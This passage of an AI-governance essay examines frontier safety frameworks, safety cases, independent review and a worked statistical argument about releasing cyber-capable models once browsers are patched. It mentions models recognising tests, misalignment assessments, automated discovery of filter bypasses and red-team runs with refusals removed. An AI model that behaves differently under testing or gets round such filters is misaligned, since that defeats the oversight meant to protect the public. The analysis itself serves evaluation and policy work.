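Like the 1998 act on computer exports, these rules require a written justification but set no standard for it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though the December 2025 assessment notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer may be able to avoid a violation by rewriting the framework before it acts. If it loosens a filter without changing the framework, these clauses don't require a justification.

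European rules could bring defences into the process differently. OpenAI's governance framework says the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Such a document could state, for example, that a release relies on browser makers fixing serious flaws within two weeks. A regulator could then check whether browser makers still meet that deadline. But OpenAI's six-monthly review can end without an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, so slower patching might go unnoticed unless OpenAI had other grounds to revisit its reasoning.

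### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed putting the burden of proof on developers across the industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

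OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering test. But perplexity measures only the model, and would be the same whether every browser in the world was patched or none was. It could therefore show when a developer must produce evidence, but not what that evidence should be.

Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories follow the rules, or what would happen to those that don't. It also sets no standard for "enough" safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a rule that makes developers stop until they have shown something would be stricter than most existing ones. But without a checker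 and a standard, developers would decide for themselves when they had shown enough.

Anthropic announced a restriction of its own on the same day, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. But it also depends on the target.

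### Safety cases and independent review

A safety case organises the evidence that these rules leave undefined. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whoever writes the case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about the overall impression.

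Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of structure to assess misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It has eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without Anthropic knowing. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training methods Anthropic used, and direct tests of the models. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

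Most safety cases for AI argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A claim of adequate defence needs the further argument that people will use the model to attack and the targets will withstand the attacks. A developer can't make that argument from its own data.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company reasonably calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A neat structure can also make a weak argument look stronger, and the company writing the case chooses its claims.

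Independent review is meant to correct for this. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, must not depend on its business, and must be approved by the Trust. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted report and publishes comments on its reasoning. But the policy requires a full review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that outsiders would need. The reviewer can't block a release. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

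A reviewer could have independently checked whether Anthropic met one of its safety goals. In February 2026 the company set out to build an automated system that would find bypasses in its biology and chemistry filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties run from April to September. Setting the pass mark in advance was good practice, but Anthropic also built the system, ran the comparison and declared success.

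### Testing one claim: patched browsers

A developer might want to lift a restriction on the grounds that "this model level no longer threatens patched browsers". OpenAI's own browser test showed that this is already false for Astra, but a developer could still claim it for an older model. That claim would need at least four smaller claims to support it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence it needs | What is known |
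|---|---|---|
| People using the model almost never produce a full attack on the current release | Repeated attacks with refusals removed, the sandbox on, skilled helpers and a large budget | Some tests used old flaws or switched the sandbox off |
| When someone does, the browser maker notices and fixes the flaw quickly | Times from first attack to fix | Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, but most had not been used in attacks |
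| Nearly everyone runs the current release | Counts of the versions in use | General patching is slow, though many browsers update themselves |
| All this will stay true until the next review | New tests after each major release or stronger model | Mythos 5.2 found bugs in Firefox that earlier models had missed |

The first claim is harder to support than it looks, because an attacker with a working browser attack can use it against anyone running the same version until the maker releases a fix and the user installs it. So the claim depends on whether any attempt anywhere succeeds. If attackers made 500 independent attempts, each with only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be more than 99%.

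To keep the chance of any success in 500 attempts below 5%, each attempt must have at most about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. By the rule of three, testers would need to see about 30,000 attempts all fail to show a rate that low. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network, the computing would cost about $5 million. A large company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the test for every important version of every major browser.

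The case would therefore have to rely heavily on the other claims and on defences that block a whole method of attack, as Mozilla's sandbox change did. Fast detection and automatic updates would also limit the damage from a successful attack. If a browser had a billion users and 95% updated within a week, 50 million would still be exposed, so a release could harm many people even after a flaw had been patched.

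Browser makers would be good reviewers of such a case because they know their software and would suffer much of the harm if the developer is wrong. The developer could give them the unrestricted model and publish the case only after they had tried to refute it. Some browser makers may also make AI models, so they should not be the only reviewers.

Suppose the reviewers run 300 attacks and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate is probably below 1%. That result is consistent with a browser the model can't break, but also with one that 500 attackers would almost certainly break. Whether the restriction stays then depends on who has the burden of proof. It stays if the developer must show that the defences suffice. If the restriction's supporters must show that the danger continues, it is lifted, and it also lapses on its expiry date unless they find a successful attack. A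 rule based on severity and reversibility would probably let the developer offer the ability through its own service, where it can restore the filter within hours, but not publish the weights.
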